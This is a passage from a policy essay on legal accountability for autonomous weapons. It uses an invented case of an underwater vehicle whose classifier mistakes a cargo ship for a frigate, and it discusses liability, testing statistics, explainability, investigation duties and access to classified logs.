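In an invented case, a navy sends an armed underwater vehicle into a busy strait for 20 days without contact. It has orders to torpedo any ship in a marked area that its classifier scores above 0.95 as a particular class of enemy frigate. On day 12, a neutral cargo ship with diesel engines similar to the frigate's passes overhead. The classifier scores the ship at 0.97, the vehicle sinks it, and 14 sailors die. The vehicle returns on day 20 with a complete, sealed log, and replaying the log produces the same score.

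The log shows that the vehicle obeyed its orders. Most of the evidence about whether those orders were acceptable is on shore:

| Who might be responsible | What someone would have to show | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Its forces did not take feasible steps to verify the target | Test results, training data and shipping forecasts, with the log |
| The officer who approved the mission | The officer intended to hit civilians or, in some courts, knowingly took the risk | Orders, briefings and warnings the officer received |
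| A more senior commander | Subordinates committed crimes, and the commander knew or should have known but did not act | Reports sent up the chain of command |
| The manufacturer | It built or tested the classifier carelessly, or hid a known weakness | Design records, contract and internal tests |

The state is the easiest to hold responsible because it answers for what its armed forces do, and it may owe compensation for violations even if no individual is guilty of a crime. But a mistaken attack is not automatically a violation. The laws of war require attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, so the cargo ship's government would have to argue that relying on this classifier in this strait did not meet that requirement.

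It is much harder to convict a person. The officer meant to sink a frigate, not to harm a cargo ship. Command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes their subordinates commit, but a vehicle can't commit a crime, and perhaps no subordinate did. In the United States, a 1988 Supreme Court decision gives the manufacturer some protection if it followed reasonably precise government specifications and disclosed the dangers it knew about.

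The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He was writing about learning machines whose behavior their makers and users may be unable to predict or control. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons in war if nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths they caused.

The HALO Act would address this by designating an accountable commander for each attack or class of attacks. It defines that commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. This could be an admiral who never saw the mission plan. The navy could discipline or dismiss the admiral, but a criminal court would still need evidence of what the admiral knew or intended.

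### The argument for judgement at deployment

Defenders of existing law can reply that the sinking leaves less of a gap than it seems to. People have long used weapons they cannot recall, including torpedoes and mines. A human decides to launch, and commanders answer for that decision under the same rules as for any other weapon. On this view, careful testing and operating limits suited to the circumstances provide the human judgement the law requires.

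This works well when an officer sends a vehicle into a small area for a few hours, knowing that no civilian ships are there, but less well over 20 days in a busy strait. Suppose the navy had tested the classifier on 300 independent recordings of merchant ships and it had never mistaken one for the frigate. By the calculation in the previous section, the error rate could still be as high as 1%. If the rate is 1% and 200 merchant ships pass within range during the patrol, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. To support a claim that the chance is below 1%, the navy would need about 60,000 trials without an error.

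An officer who had seen the test results and the shipping forecast would therefore have had good reason to refuse. That officer could be questioned, and the evidence would be the test report, the forecast and proof that the officer received them. The vehicle's log shows only that the vehicle stayed within its limits. Judgement at deployment can support accountability only if the navy records that judgement as carefully as it records the vehicle's actions.

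Circumstances can also change. If shipping companies rerouted their vessels through the strait on day eight, the officer's decision on day one may have been reasonable and the attack on day 12 still indefensible. The December 2025 draft from Geneva asked states to limit a weapon's targets, area, duration and number of attacks, and to ensure that people could deactivate it in time "and/or" that it could deactivate itself. People can't deactivate a silent vehicle, so it has to deactivate itself. If the vehicle's permission to attack had expired after seven days, it would not have sunk the cargo ship.

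The log matters more for later deployments. Once the navy has read it, everyone involved knows that the classifier confuses the cargo ship's engine with the frigate's. If an officer deploys the same version again and it sinks another cargo ship, the officer will have knowingly taken that risk.

### The argument that no record replaces control

Campaigners for a new treaty think accountability has to be established before an attack. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, told the March session that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Article 36 argues that accountability follows from control, so some of the separate rules on accountability belong in the sections on control. Even a perfect log would come too late for the 14 sailors, and it may lead investigators only to a network's score, which no one chose or can be punished for.

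Control in this sense is sometimes possible without a live link. Article 36 supports limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and wants users to understand how the weapon is likely to behave where they use it. A short patrol in an empty sea might meet that requirement, but the 20-day patrol would not, because nobody could predict which ships the classifier would meet and nobody had checked how it would respond to their engines. Campaigners and defenders of existing law therefore disagree partly about how much an officer must know at launch, and about whether that should be a new legal duty.

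The ICRC also wants states to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as warships and tanks. The vehicle would then not need to determine whether a cargo ship was carrying weapons. This restriction would not have saved the ship in this case, because the vehicle's orders already allowed it to attack only frigates.

Human control does not guarantee accountability either. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them. The ship's recorded data showed that it was climbing, which helped investigators understand the mistake, but no officer was court-martialled. The United States later agreed to compensate the families without admitting legal liability.

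Stop Killer Robots asked the September session to keep traceability and explainability in the text as ways of achieving control, but it rejects the idea that records can make up for a lack of control.

### The argument for a limited duty to explain

Australia's and the United Kingdom's proposals would require enough explanation for people to make lawful decisions, not an explanation of every calculation in a network. It is hard to say how much is enough, but the cargo ship case suggests an answer that engineers could test.

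Before departure, the navy could give the approving officer a list of the civilian ships that the classifier most often confuses with the frigate, with the error rates. After an attack, engineers could replay the recording and remove one sound at a time. If the score falls from 0.97 to 0.40 without the engine hum, and the training data contain no cargo ships with this engine, investigators could identify people who could have noticed the gap, such as those who assembled the data or signed the test report.

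Under a limited duty, if the navy could not produce the list of confusing ships, the officer would also know that nobody had checked. Such a duty is easier to enforce than a general demand for explainability, because an inspector can ask for the list before the vehicle leaves.

The HALO Act requires explainability "to the greatest extent possible" but does not specify whether that means possible with the chosen classifier or with a simpler one. If it means the chosen classifier, the standard could achieve very little, because a contractor could choose a network that nobody can explain, provide the best explanation available and comply. If simpler classifiers count, the contractor would have to show why one based on a few physical measurements would not be adequate.

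### Investigating an attack that nobody saw

States have to investigate credible allegations of serious violations. In Geneva, Pakistan and Ukraine said this duty already exists in customary law. Russia wanted to delete the paragraph on internal investigations, which it considered interference in domestic affairs, and Pakistan answered that each state could decide how to organise its own investigations. Investigators would therefore usually belong to the government whose forces carried out the attack.

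They also have to learn that there is something to investigate. In the invented case, the navy doesn't learn of the sinking until day 20. The cargo ship's owner knows that the ship sank, but may not know whether a torpedo hit it, or whose. Survivors can't wait that long for rescue. The laws of war require the parties to take all possible measures to search for shipwrecked people after an engagement, but a silent vehicle can't pick them up or tell anyone where they are.

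Designers could make the vehicle report as soon as it fires. The explosion reveals that a weapon is nearby, so silence protects the vehicle less after an attack than before it. If a receiver is in range, a 500-byte decision record takes four seconds to send at 1 kilobit a second. If none is, the vehicle could release a small radio buoy. The message should include the position of the attack so that rescuers know where to look. An enemy could use the message to hunt the vehicle, and the navy would have to weigh that risk against the sailors' lives before the vehicle departs.

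### Who may read a classified log

Under both the directive and the HALO Act, explanations go to the department's own people, and the bill requires them to have the necessary clearance. Congress would receive incident reports, and the bill would update whistleblower protections so that staff could report concerns to oversight officials. Neither the directive nor the bill gives the dead sailors' families or the cargo ship's government a right to see the log.

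Navies have good reasons to keep this information secret. The decision record contains the 0.95 threshold, and an analysis of the score would show which sounds affect it most. An enemy who knew both could change the engine noise of its frigates so that they passed as cargo ships, or make a decoy that drew the vehicle's torpedoes. But secrecy also protects a navy from embarrassment, and an outsider can't tell which reason applies.

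International courts have limited power to make states hand over military records. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice asked the United Kingdom for naval orders concerning its ships' passage. The British government refused, citing naval secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion against it from the refusal.

With the hash trees described earlier, the navy could prove that the record of the attack was genuine without revealing the rest of the log, provided the vehicle's commitments had reached an outside authority. But the navy could also choose which records to reveal. Suppose the classifier had given another cargo ship a score of 0.94 on day nine, just below the threshold. The navy might prefer to keep that record secret because it would suggest that the mistake was systematic.

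Someone outside the chain of command therefore has to read the whole log. A cleared inspector could do this immediately and give the cargo ship's government a summary of the time, the position, the classifier's label and any earlier near misses. The navy could release the full record once it had retired the classifier, much as the minefield rules delay disclosure while troops remain in the field. The navy would have to agree to these arrangements before the vehicle departed, because after a sinking it would have a strong reason to refuse.
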